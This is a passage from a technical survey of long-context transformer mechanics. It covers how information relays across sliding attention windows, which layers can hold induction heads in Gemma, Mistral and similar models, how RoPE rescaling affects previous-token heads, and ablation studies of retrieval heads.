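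Information that a model computes in its later layers has few layers left to carry it forward. *CItruS* (2024), a paper on choosing which cache entries to delete, argues that some kinds of information about a token may therefore vanish after a few window lengths, since models appear to handle particular kinds of information in particular layers. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) is more optimistic. Its method leaves the lower layers unrestricted and then narrows the window layer by layer, on the assumption that the lower layers have already moved early content forward. The paper proves a limit on how much attention this cuts off, but only if attention falls exponentially with distance. Both papers use these claims to justify their designs, and neither claim is a measurement of how much information survives being passed between windows.

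### Five models with a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested relays by checking what models could still answer. They used five trained models without further training: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Mistral 7B v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They fed in the prompt one token at a time and, in every layer, kept keys and values for only the latest 512 positions. After each new token, they deleted the oldest entry and left the others unchanged. They call this method Rolling-KV.

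In the *Last Window* comparison, the model saw only the final 512 tokens and computed all their states from scratch. In the *Full Prompt* comparison, it processed the whole prompt under its normal attention rules.

Each prompt contained a secret code, then neutral filler about trees, roads and weather, and finally a question asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible one-token answers, which the prompt did not list as options. A trial counted as correct if the right answer scored highest, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The first two experiments had 100 trials for each model, condition and distance.

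DeLise and Cromelin measured the code's distance from the edge of the final 512-token window. At offset 0, the code is the first token inside that window. At +1, it is just outside, but the last token can still attend to it because the software deletes an entry only after processing the next token. From +2 on, the last token cannot attend to the code directly.

At +1 all five models scored 100% with the rolling cache, while the Last Window average was 24.4%. At +2 the models' scores differed. The second experiment introduced the code with a longer phrase ("The secret code is defined by the following identifier:"), and the researchers measured accuracy up to +10.

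| Model | Short definition, +2 | Long definition, +2 | Long definition, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, a model that only guesses will often score anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so the smallest model's 32% and 30% are not evidence of a relay. The other differences at +2 are too large to be due to chance, except possibly Qwen2.5 3B's 35%.

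At +2, a model could answer correctly without the filler tokens storing anything about the code. The prompt ends with a question of about ten tokens, and the code left the cache just before the last one. Earlier tokens in the question could still attend to the code directly, after the model had processed what the question asked for, and the final token could get the answer from one of them. At +10, the code left the cache at about the first word of the question, so the question tokens had almost no direct access to it. Mistral's 89% and Glimmer's 96% at +10 are therefore better evidence that filler tokens had stored something about the code.

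DeLise and Cromelin distinguish two ways in which older text can still help. They call one of these *contextualized representations as carriers*. The code is still in the cache, but the phrase that identified it as the secret has gone. The model computed the code's key and value while that phrase was in view, so the cache entry can itself mark the token as the secret. This needs no chain of steps, because the last token reads the code's own entry. In the second experiment, at offset 0, the rolling cache averaged 95.8%, against 40.2% for Last Window, and all five models benefited from such carriers.

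They call the other *latent information relay*. Here the code's own entry has also left the cache, so another token still in the cache must have taken up the information earlier. This is a relay in the sense used in the previous section.

A third experiment made the relay harder. After 128 tokens of filler, the prompt defined the secret as whatever followed a certain marker. It then contained 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker with the code, more filler and the question. In the hardest cases, the code was 32 to 256 positions outside the final window, and at least 512 tokens of filler separated the definition from the code. The model had to keep the definition in usable form until the code appeared, then keep the code after its entry had disappeared.

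Glimmer averaged 62.9% in those cases and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to 25%. If each answer was either recalled or guessed at random, Glimmer recalled the answer about half the time and Mistral about a fifth. When the gap was shorter than one window but the code was still outside the final window, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. Last Window accuracy was generally near 25% once the code was outside the final window, and Full Prompt accuracy stayed high.

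This experiment also removes the shortcut through the question. At 32 or more positions outside the window, the code had left the cache before the question began, so filler tokens had to hold the answer. Glimmer's score fell from 95.4% to 62.9% when the gap grew, which suggests that the model used the announcement and didn't rely only on a lone marked code standing out from bland filler.

The distances in these experiments are still modest. The code was at most 767 positions, or 1.5 windows, before the end of the prompt, which two attention steps can cover. The announcement had to travel farther, up to about two windows, to reach the code. Even with evenly spread attention and α = 0.95, information in a 52-layer model like Glimmer would travel 1.3 windows on average when all routes are counted. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that almost nothing gets past 1.5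 windows, but they provide very little evidence about a relay of 20 steps.

DeLise and Cromelin list several limits of their evidence. It is behavioural, so it shows that the model can use some of the surviving information, but not where that information is or how much there is. Choosing the best of four answers requires far less information than a copy of the original text contains. A wrong answer does not prove that the information is gone, because the model may hold it in a form it cannot use for that question.

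The conditions were also far from normal use. The rolling cache cut Mistral's window to an eighth of its normal size and the window of Glimmer's local layers to a quarter. The software cropped Glimmer's 13 global layers to 512 positions as well. The experiment shows that Glimmer can relay information from window to window when it has no other route, but not how much it does so when its global layers work as intended.

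Mistral and Glimmer are also the only two of the five with sliding windows in their published architecture, which DeLise and Cromelin call suggestive. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since Llama 3.1 8B is larger than Mistral 7B and did worse. But the models also differ in training data, architecture and numerical precision, so DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models with and without a rolling cache. They ran Glimmer, for example, with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

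The weaker models may also have done worse because the rolling cache deletes the first few tokens, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Models trained with full attention tend to put much of their attention on these tokens, called *attention sinks*, and can fail badly without them. In the third experiment, though, four of the five models still did well on prompts long enough for the first tokens to have been deleted, when the code was visible and the announcement was less than a window away from it.

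### Longer texts

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* used longer texts and kept the sinks. It restricted Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining, to a window of 512 positions that always included the first four tokens. It then tested the model on three versions of a "needle in a haystack" task, in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. With full attention, the model scored between 99.8% and 100% on all three.

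If the facts are spread evenly over the text, the window covers a known share of them, and any accuracy above that share suggests that information is being passed from window to window.

| Text length (tokens) | Share of the text inside the window | Accuracy on the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| about 500 | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| about 1,000 | about 50% | 69.0%, 85.2%, 90.4% |
| about 2,000 | about 25% | 33.6%, 51.0%, 64.8% |
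| about 4,000 | about 12.5% | 19.0%, 23.0%, 23.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the model found many facts that the last token could not attend to. At 4,000 tokens, the share of facts it found exceeded the share the last token could attend to by 6 to 11 percentage points, less than one additional window would have added. This agrees with Llama's results with the rolling cache, which were good just past the boundary and declined soon after. The estimate depends on the facts being spread evenly, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

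With a narrower window of 128 positions, the model did worse, scoring between 9.2% and 17.2% at 4,000 tokens. The researchers also gave five models a window of 512 and tested them on texts of up to 16,000 tokens with RULER, a benchmark that includes retrieval and tracing variables through a text. The models scored between 17.8% and 26.7%, compared with 98.2% to 99.9% with full attention. All five had been trained with full attention, so their training had not required them to pass facts from window to window. A model trained with windows might do better, as Mistral's results with the rolling cache suggest.

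### Which tokens and heads do the relaying?

Researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone which tokens carried the information. They have to intervene on the intermediate states, and two studies have done this for relays over short stretches of text.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* found a two-stage relay. One set of heads identifies, at the shape token, which object the prompt refers to, and the 16 relay heads then carry the result to the colon. When the researchers replaced the values that the relay heads read, one token at a time, most of the effect came from the shape token.

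*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how models assemble a word that the tokenizer has split into several pieces. The meaning of the whole word has to form at its last piece, so information about the first piece must reach the last. The researchers paired runs in which the model assembled the word successfully with runs in which it failed, then copied the internal states of the middle pieces from the failed run into the successful one. The middle pieces were the same tokens in both runs, so any damage at the last piece had to come from information that the middle pieces picked up from elsewhere and passed on.

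Each middle piece mattered only in two or three adjacent layers, and these layers were about one layer higher for each successive piece. This is the expected pattern if information moves forward one token per layer. In longer words, each middle piece mattered less by itself but all of them together mattered more, so the information took several parallel paths.

Parallel paths would make a relay harder to find in a long text. If fifty filler tokens each hold part of a code, replacing the state of any one of them may change nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude there is no relay. Replacing whole stretches of tokens at once avoids this mistake.

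The same method would fit the rolling cache, and DeLise and Cromelin name interventions on the retained entries as a next step. An experimenter could run two prompts that differ only in the code, wait until the code's tokens have left both caches, and then replace the keys and values of a block of filler tokens in one run with those from the other. If that block carries the code, the model should switch to the other run's answer. Repeating the test for each block and layer would show where the code is at each point, and how much of the effect remains after each further window.

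## In which layers can induction heads work?

When a text repeats a phrase, language models can often continue it the way it went before. If a contract names "Ilse Varga" on its first page and "Ilse" comes up again several pages later, a model can predict "Varga" even if the name never appeared in its training data. Much of this ability comes from *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Researchers understand this circuit well enough to work out which layers it can occupy from the window size and the layer schedule.

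*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* traces retrieval heads, which fetch passages from far back in a text, to two earlier studies of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit in 2021 in small transformers built only from attention layers, and Olsson and colleagues studied it in larger models in 2022.

### The two steps of the circuit

Suppose "Ilse" is at position 500, "Varga" at 501 and "Ilse" again at 3,500. Each name is a single token, and neither appears in between.

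A *previous-token head* prepares for the induction head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, whether or not any token appears again later. The state at position 501 then encodes both "Varga" and the fact that "Ilse" came just before it.

The induction head sits in a later layer and uses these marks. At position 3,500, the current token is "Ilse", and the head's query matches any key with the mark "comes right after Ilse", so position 501 gets the highest score. The head copies "Varga" from there into the residual stream at position 3,500, which raises the probability of "Varga" as the next token.

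Elhage and colleagues called the two halves of such a head the QK circuit (queries and keys, for finding the position) and the OV circuit (values and output, for copying). *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads that can break a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In an induction head that copies literally, the largest contribution comes from "current token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key. When a later head's key uses information written by an earlier head, as it does here, researchers call it *K-composition*.

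An induction head of this kind uses the output of a previous-token head to find its match, so it must be at least one layer above that head. Layer 0 therefore cannot hold one, even if that layer is global.

Previous-token heads appear very early in practice. *05 induction heads*, an online tutorial, measured the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B on the words "The quick brown fox". The strongest previous-token head was in layer 0, with a score of 0.75. Four words are a very small test, but they are enough to show the pattern.

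### The gap between repeats

A previous-token head attends one position back, which every window allows, so it can be in a local or global layer. If two occurrences of a token are d positions apart, the induction head attends from the later one to the token after the earlier one, a distance of d − 1. A local layer allows distances up to W − 1, so a local induction head can make the match if d is at most W. For a longer gap, the induction head must be in a global layer above a previous-token head.

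In the example, d is 3,000. Gemma 2's window of 4,096 tokens includes position 501, so the mask allows heads in its local layers to make the match. In Gemma 3, a local head at position 3,500 can attend only to positions 2,477 to 3,500, so only a global head can reach "Varga". The earliest layer that can hold the induction head is layer 5, the first global layer, and any of layers 0 to 4 can hold the previous-token head.

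For Gemma 2, the answer for longer gaps depends on which layers are local. Hugging Face's code in *modular gemma2* assigns the sliding window to layer 0 and alternates from there, so even-numbered layers are local and odd-numbered layers are global. The same calculation for five models gives the layers that can hold an induction head:

| Model | Window | Repeats 3,000 tokens apart | Repeats 5,000 tokens apart |
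|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4,096 | 1 to 31 | none |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 1 to 25 | 1, 3, 5, … 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 3, 7, 11, … 51 | 3, 7, 11, … 51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,024 | 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 | 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 | 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 |

The row for Muse Glimmer assumes the schedule of three local layers to one global layer.

The table covers only direct reads. In principle, Gemma 3 could relay "Varga" from position 501 to 3,500 in three local steps. But the tokens in between would have to carry "Ilse is followed by Varga" before anything in the text indicates that Ilse will return. A passage of 3,000 tokens contains about 3,000 such pairs, and any of them could be needed later. The models that DeLise and Cromelin tested carried a code past their window, but the prompt had introduced it as a secret. A relay may therefore work for a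 few conspicuous pairs, but copying arbitrary repeats over long distances needs a global layer.

Local heads can still help with a long document if the name recurs often enough. If "Ilse Varga" also appears at positions 1,500 and 2,500, each gap is 1,000 tokens, and a local induction head in Gemma 3 can copy from the most recent occurrence. Global induction heads matter most for names and phrases that recur after a long gap.

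They must also make a separate long-distance read for each token when a model copies a long passage. Once the model has written "Varga" at position 3,501, it needs the token at position 502. The state at 501 cannot contain that token, because the causal mask stops information from moving backwards. Local heads therefore cannot take over after the first token.

Reusing keys and values across layers adds another restriction. In Gemma 4 E4B, an induction head in layer 41 uses keys computed in layer 23, so it can match only previous-token information that was already in the residual stream at layer 23. A previous-token head in layer 24 would be too late to help, even though it is 17 layers before the induction head.

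### Matches that are not exact

Some induction heads match by sound, meaning or position in a list, and these seem to need more layers beneath them. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one such head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained a feature for coming after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

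A loose match depends on features that earlier layers computed at the source and at the current position. In Gemma 3, layer 5 has only five layers beneath it. These are ample for marking each token with its predecessor but may be too few for rhyme or translation. If so, loose matches beyond the window would have to happen in layer 11, 17 or later. This is an inference from the schedule, because Anthropic has not published the layer schedule of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Luger and colleagues did not compare layer types.

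### The induction heads of Gemma-2-2B

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, surveyed all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers with 8 heads each). They mainly measured how far a head's output departs from what its average attention over a large body of text would predict. They also gave each head an induction score by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens repeated back to back and measuring how much attention went from each token in the second copy to the position right after that token's first occurrence. A score of 1 would mean that all the attention went there.

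The strongest induction head was L15H0 (layer 15, head 0), with a score of 0.94. Adler and colleagues also identified L17H3, L22H4 and L4H4 as induction heads. They did not separate the results by layer type, but the layer numbers are enough to do so:

| Head | Layer type | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| L15H0 | global | 0.94 |
| L17H3 | global | 0.37 |
| L22H4 | local | 0.35 |
| L4H4 | local | 0.33 |

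Two of the four heads are local and two are global, which is the split expected by chance in a model that alternates the two layer types. The published table includes only the 15 heads that depart most from average behaviour, so other heads could score above 0.33 but behave more predictably on ordinary text. Across all 208 heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.45. The two local heads do show that induction in Gemma 2 isn't limited to global layers.

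Adler and colleagues also split each head's departure from the average into a part that comes from unusual attention and a part that comes from unusual content at the attended tokens. Unusual attention made up 60% of the total for L15H0 and 63% for L4H4, compared with an average of 52% across the model. This fits the circuit, since one would expect it from heads that attend to whichever token follows an earlier match.

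L15H0 was also almost inactive on ordinary web text. Measured one occurrence at a time, its departure from average behaviour ranked 203rd of 208 heads. Exact repeats are too rare in ordinary text to trigger it often, so an experimenter who looked only at such text could miss the model's strongest induction head.

The model as a whole predicts short repeated sequences well. Adler and colleagues gave it 12 random tokens followed by part of the same sequence, and it ranked the correct next token first at least 98% of the time. Shuffling the context raised the loss (prediction error) on these prompts by 5.03 nats, but by only 0.21 nats on random tokens without a repeat. The predictions therefore depended on token order, as induction requires.

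### Why a short test cannot separate the layer types

None of these results shows what L4H4 and L22H4 do when the repeat is more than 4,096 tokens back. When a text fits within the window, Gemma 2's sliding-window and global layers have the same attention mask. They also use the same position encoding, since Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a single RoPE base of 10,000 for the model. On such a text, a head in layer 4 therefore works exactly as it would if layer 4 were global.

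In Gemma 2, a test that repeats a whole sequence back to back cannot put the target outside a local head's window without exceeding the model's intended maximum length. The gap between repeats equals the length of the sequence, so the sequence would need at least 4,097 tokens to get past the window. The two copies together would then need at least 8,194 tokens, and the maximum is 8,192.

To separate the layer types, an experimenter could place a random pair of tokens early in the text, add filler that contains neither of them, and then repeat the first token of the pair. The gap could range from a few hundred tokens to about 8,000. L4H4 could still attend to the target at a gap of 4,096, but at 4,097 the mask blocks that position, so its attention there must be zero. At that gap, the experimenter would check whether L15H0 still attends to the target and whether the model still predicts the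 right token. If accuracy falls at 4,097, the local heads contributed to the prediction in a way that the global heads do not fully replace.

The local heads may not work at every distance below 4,096 tokens. The mask would let L4H4 match the two mentions of "Ilse" 3,000 tokens apart, but a high score on short repeats does not show that it does.

### Where the heads sit in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Nobody appears to have published induction scores for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 that separate local from global layers, but the data to do so is public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has added Anthropic's viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Its head finder ranks heads by induction score, among other measures, and the scores can be downloaded.

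Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B-IT*, the page for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, opens with eight top heads: two in layer 5, one in layer 11, three in layer 17, one in layer 29 and one in layer 47. All five layers are among the model's 8 global layers, out of 48 in total. If eight heads were picked at random, the chance that all of them would be in global layers is less than one in a million. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B*, the page for the base model, lists heads in the same five layers, which suggests that instruction tuning did not create the pattern.

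These lists probably rank heads by induction score, the first of four measures in the finder's menu. The others are previous-token score, attention entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention) and self-attention. Anyone relying on the pattern should select the measure by hand.

Larger models do not show such a clean split. The list on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* includes the global heads L5H16 and L11H0, but also the local head L8H23. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, five of the top eight heads are global (two in layer 5 and one each in layers 23, 41 and 59), and the other three are in layers 3 and 28, which are local. A sixth of the layers are global, so eight heads picked at random would include five or more global ones about once in 200 draws.

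All four lists include at least one head in layer 5, the earliest layer where a head can match a repeat beyond the window. If the lists rank heads by induction score, long-range induction forms about as low in the stack as the layer schedule allows.

The way these scores are computed can favour global heads. Neuronpedia follows Luger and colleagues in defining a head's score as its average attention on pairs of tokens that match the literal copying pattern. It computes this average on a large collection of ordinary text. If the text samples are longer than 1,024 tokens, some of these pairs lie outside the window, and a local head gets zero on them. A local head that copies well over short distances would then score lower than an equally good global head.

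If Neuronpedia's samples are shorter than 1,024 tokens, the mask cannot explain the difference, which would have to come from training. Gemma 3 trained mostly on texts of 32,000 tokens, where a global head could learn from every repeat and a local head only from those within 1,024 tokens. Gemma 2's local heads had a window four times as large and could learn from more of the repeats, which would fit the even split among the four heads in Gemma-2-2B. The length of Neuronpedia's samples is therefore the most useful missing fact. Computing the score only on pairs less than 1,024 tokens apart would remove the mask's effect.

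Luger and colleagues warn that the score counts only exact token matches. A head that matches by rhyme or meaning can score low, so the lists are weak evidence of where this looser kind of induction takes place.

### Does the larger RoPE base make the previous token harder to find?

The larger RoPE base in Gemma 3's global layers, and the rescaling of positions in its bigger models, could affect the two steps of the induction circuit in opposite ways. This is an inference from the RoPE formula, and nobody has measured the effect.

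A previous-token head has to tell the token one position back from the token two positions back. With RoPE, it can do this only through pairs of numbers that turn noticeably from one token to the next. In a head whose queries and keys each have 256 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, there are 128 such pairs. With RoPE base b, pair i (counted from 0) turns by

$$b^{-i/128}$$

radians per token. The fastest pair always turns by 1 radian, whatever the base. A larger base slows the rest.

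The rescaling matters more. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team used a method similar to positional interpolation, which divides every position by a constant, to extend the global layers of the 4B, 12B and 27B models. With a constant of 8, even the fastest pair turns by only an eighth of a radian per token. The table compares the three settings for a head of this size:

| Setting | Turn of the fastest pair per token | Pairs that turn at least 0.1 radians per token | Pairs that turn less than 0.5 radians over 3,000 tokens |
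|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10,000 (local layers) | 57° | 33 | 7 |
| Base 1,000,000 (global layers, Gemma 3 1B) | 57° | 22 | 47 |
| Base 1,000,000, positions divided by 8 (global layers, 4B and larger) | 7° | 3 | 66 |

If the fastest-rotating pair's contribution to the score peaks at the previous token, it is 46% lower one token to either side without rescaling, but only 0.8% lower with it. A head in a rescaled global layer would need to weight this pair about 59 times as heavily to get the same preference for the previous token from it. Gemma 3 also normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which limits how much a head can raise its scores by lengthening these vectors. Previous-token heads should therefore be easier to build in Gemma 3's local layers.

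The larger base alone is a weaker obstacle. Llama 3.2 1B uses a base of 500,000 in every layer, and the tutorial still found a strong previous-token head in layer 0. However, that model's scaling changes only the slow pairs, so this result is not evidence about the effect of dividing every position by 8.

The rescaling came at the end of pre-training, after global previous-token heads had formed, which could make things worse for them. A head that had learned to attend one token back would attend most strongly eight tokens back right after the change, because each rotary pair now turns as far over eight tokens as it did over one. The remaining training could repair this, but a previous-token head in a local layer would not need repair.

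Rescaling the rotary position encoding in global layers probably helps the induction head itself. The head uses content to find a token that comes right after "Ilse", and it doesn't matter whether that token is 2,999 or 3,000 tokens back. Rotary pairs that turn quickly interfere with this match, because their contribution to the score depends on the exact distance. At 3,000 tokens, only 7 of the 128 pairs stay nearly still in a layer with base 10,000, compared with 66 in a rescaled global layer. Gemma 2 uses base 10,000 in every layer, so this interference affects its local and global heads equally when they match over thousands of tokens.

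On this account, local layers are well suited to marking each token with its predecessor, and global layers to finding that mark from far away. The division is sharper in Muse Glimmer, whose global layers have no rotary encoding. A global head there cannot use rotation to pick out the previous token, but it can still match a mark that a local layer has left.

Neuronpedia's previous-token score could be used to check this in Gemma 3. If the rescaling matters, strong previous-token heads should be rare in the global layers of the 4B, 12B and 27B models and more common in those of the 1B model, which kept the unscaled rotation. However, a difference could also come from the 1B model's much smaller size.

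## Which layers retrieve facts from far back in the text?

Induction heads continue a phrase that the text repeats, but answering a question about a long document usually takes more than that. If page 2 of a contract sets the deposit at 4,300 euros, and someone asks on page 60 how large it is, the model has to find one sentence among thousands and copy the amount from it. Researchers call the attention heads that do this *retrieval heads*.

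Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, coined the term and proposed a way to find these heads. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, where the hidden sentence with the answer is called the needle. While the model writes its answer, the researchers record where each head puts its highest attention weight. A head retrieves a token if that weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes the same token next. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the resulting score as the overlap between g, the tokens that head h retrieves, and k, the tokens of the needle, over a set of tests T:

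$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T} \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that retrieves 4 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.4 on that test.

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every long-context model they examined, making up less than 5% of all heads. Versions of a model with further training used the same retrieval heads as the original. They also argued that some methods of compressing the context lose facts because they disable these heads. This fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its ability to find distant facts when researchers gave every layer a window of 512 tokens.

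The score counts only word-for-word copying, so it misses heads that fetch a passage the model then rephrases. Later studies use other scores, so their lists of heads are not directly comparable.

### Where the heads sit when every layer is global

In a model with only global layers, retrieval heads can form at any depth. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, located these heads in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 global layers with 32 heads each, and in Google's interleaved Gemma-4-E4B. They number layers and heads from 1, but the numbers below start from 0.

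Their task was counting. They inserted records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into about 10,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays and asked how many records there were. In the direct mode, the model has to give the number immediately after the prefix "Total:". A head that helps should attend from that last token to all the records, so Shan and colleagues defined a *broad retrieval score*. Let m_j be the share of the head's attention that falls on record j, M the sum over all N records, and p_j = m_j/M. Then

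$$B = \frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j.$$

The factor e^H is the effective number of records the head attends to. If a head spreads 60% of its attention evenly over ten records, e^H is 10 and the score is 0.6. If it puts the same 60% on one record, the score is 0.06.

In Qwen3-8B, the high scores were mainly in layers 21 to 28, just past the middle of the stack. The researchers selected the top 32 heads for further tests, fewer than 3% of the model's 1,152.

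Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B with a different method. They gave the model questions that need several facts and ranked the paragraphs by how much attention each layer gave them. The right paragraph ranked high in only certain layers, most of them in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to find the paragraph for the part of the question that can be answered on its own, and later layers found the paragraphs for the parts that depend on that answer. A lookup that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a later layer. In an all-global model that can be the next layer, while in Gemma 3 it is usually six layers later.

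### What the heads of Mistral 7B attend to

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of a version of Mistral 7B that has full attention over 32,000 tokens, unlike v0.1, which uses a sliding window. Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention by the kind of token it fell on, leaving out attention sinks.

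About half of this attention went to the latest 64 tokens, and 18% went to content words farther back. Distant content words were the largest single category for 490 heads, and every layer had some of these heads.

Heads whose attention helps predict the next word are found in a narrower range of layers. Oskin looked for heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, so that copying what came after it gives a good prediction. He chose 16 such heads on one half of the novels and repeated the selection on the other half. Thirteen heads appeared both times, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin considers them the same kind of head that Wu and colleagues described.

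He then compared them with the layers that read a planted code from beyond the latest 8,192 tokens. In 16 trials, attention to the distant code peaked in layer 15, at 23.5%. Roughly the same layers therefore read distant content within a short passage and a planted item at long range. Oskin did not check whether the same heads do both, and he did not ablate any head.

An interleaved model might well separate the two jobs. Where Oskin's 13 to 16 heads did better than a simple text-matching rule, the median distance to the word they selected was 72 tokens on one half of the novels and 127 on the other, and nine out of ten selected words were less than 900 tokens away. Gemma 3's local layers could cover nearly all of these distances, but retrieving the planted code would need a global layer or a relay. In ZGCM-1, which has 32 layers like Mistral 7B, layer 17 is the only global layer between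 layers 15 and 22.

Oskin also found that retrieval depends on how the question is worded. When the question used the item's own name, Mistral 7B answered correctly about nine times in ten with the item 32,000 tokens back. When the question described the item without sharing a content word with it, models did about as well at 1,000 tokens but almost never succeeded at 32,000 or 128,000, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A model might therefore find a distant mention of the deposit when asked about "the deposit" but miss it when asked about "the money paid up front". These models have global attention in every layer, so being able to attend to the whole text does not guarantee retrieval.

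Oskin also tested when the matching happens by hiding the planted passage from some positions in the question, with three similar passages present as competitors. The model read the passage reliably when it was visible from the question's key word, "deposit", onwards, but only about a quarter of the time when it was visible only to the token that predicts the answer. Much of the matching therefore happens at the key word, and later layers use the result at the answer position. In an interleaved model, a global head could make the match at the key word, and local heads could carry the content across the last few tokens. A scan of attention from the final token alone would miss that global head.

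### The same search in Gemma-4-E4B

Gemma-4-E4B's seven global layers are 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35 and 41. Shan and colleagues scored only the 56 heads in these layers (8 per layer) and left out the 280 in local layers. Local layers have a 512-token window, so a local head at the end of a 10,000-token text can attend to only the last 5% of it. Local heads would score close to zero on almost every record, so leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to find heads that read distant facts directly.

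The high broad retrieval scores were mainly in layers 29 to 35, counting from 0, which the researchers label L30–36. Only two of these seven layers, 29 and 35, are global, so this range is really two separate layers. The researchers chose the top six heads for their later tests.

| Model | Layers | Global layers | What the study looked for | Where the strongest heads sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (full attention), Oskin | 32 | all | copying from an earlier occurrence of a word | 15–22 |
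| Llama 3.2 3B, Fu and colleagues | 28 | all | high attention to the right paragraph | mostly second half |
| Qwen3-8B, Shan and colleagues | 36 | all | attention spread over all records | 21–28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Shan and colleagues | 42 | 7 | attention spread over all records | 29 and 35 |

Relative to each model's total depth, Gemma's two layers are about as deep as Qwen's band or slightly deeper. We would expect this if retrieval develops at a similar depth in both models and Gemma has to use the nearest global layers. But the comparison covers one model of each kind, and the two differ in size, training data and much else.

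The study shows which global layers in Gemma-4-E4B do most of the direct reading from the answer position. It scored only global layers, so it cannot show that retrieval happens only there. Local heads may still move content before or after the global read. The broad retrieval score would not detect this, because it measures only attention from the answer position to the records themselves.

This model's reuse of keys and values also helps explain the depth at which retrieval happens. Heads in layers 29 and 35 match against the same keys as heads in layer 23, so if they attend to the records more, the difference must come from their queries, which are computed after more layers of processing at the answer position.

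*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) describes how local heads can reach a distant fact directly. Its method keeps selected cache entries from a long dialogue and stores them side by side. Gemma-4-12B's local window then covers the last 1,024 stored entries, which can include a fact that was originally much further back. The paper compares this with normal serving, where entries keep their original positions and the local mask applies to those positions. When the retained entries fitted inside one window, the two versions gave the same overall answer counts and the same first token in 29 of 32 cases. The paper limits its concern about a mismatch to its dialogues of 21,000 to 66,000 tokens. Retrieval results from a compressed cache may therefore overstate what the model's local layers can do on the original text.

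### What happens when researchers remove the heads

A head can attend strongly to a record without contributing to the answer. Shan and colleagues tested whether selected heads contribute by setting their output to zero at the answer position and letting the model write its count. They used 100 new prompts per model, with one to five records each. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

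| Model | Heads removed | Change in count, selected heads | Change in count, random heads | Correct answers that became wrong, selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 1,152 | 54.5% | 4.0% | 67.5% / 8.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6 of 56 | 24.7% | 6.0% | 33.3% / 12.5% |

The change in count is measured as its absolute value divided by the true number of records. In both models, the selected heads matter far more than random ones, so the broad retrieval score identifies heads that the models use.

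The effect in Gemma is less than half that in Qwen, even though the researchers removed a larger share of the heads they had scored. Two thirds of Gemma's correct answers remained correct. The information needed for those answers could have come through the other global heads, or through question tokens that had already gathered it, since the researchers removed the heads only at the answer position. With one to five records, a model that has lost the count can also guess correctly fairly often. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

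The control for Gemma is also less independent than the one for Qwen. If all six selected heads are in layers 29 and 35, the researchers drew the random sets from just 16 heads, including the selected ones. A typical random set would then contain about two selected heads. This would make the random heads look more important than they are, so the real contrast may be larger than 24.7% against 6.0%.

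### Finding the records one at a time

In thinking mode, both models usually list the records one by one and then give the total. Just before each new item, the model has to find the next record in the text. Shan and colleagues measured this with a *targeted retrieval score*. If q_k is the token just before the model writes item k, S_k is the set of tokens in record k, and A(q, s) is the head's attention from q to s, the score is

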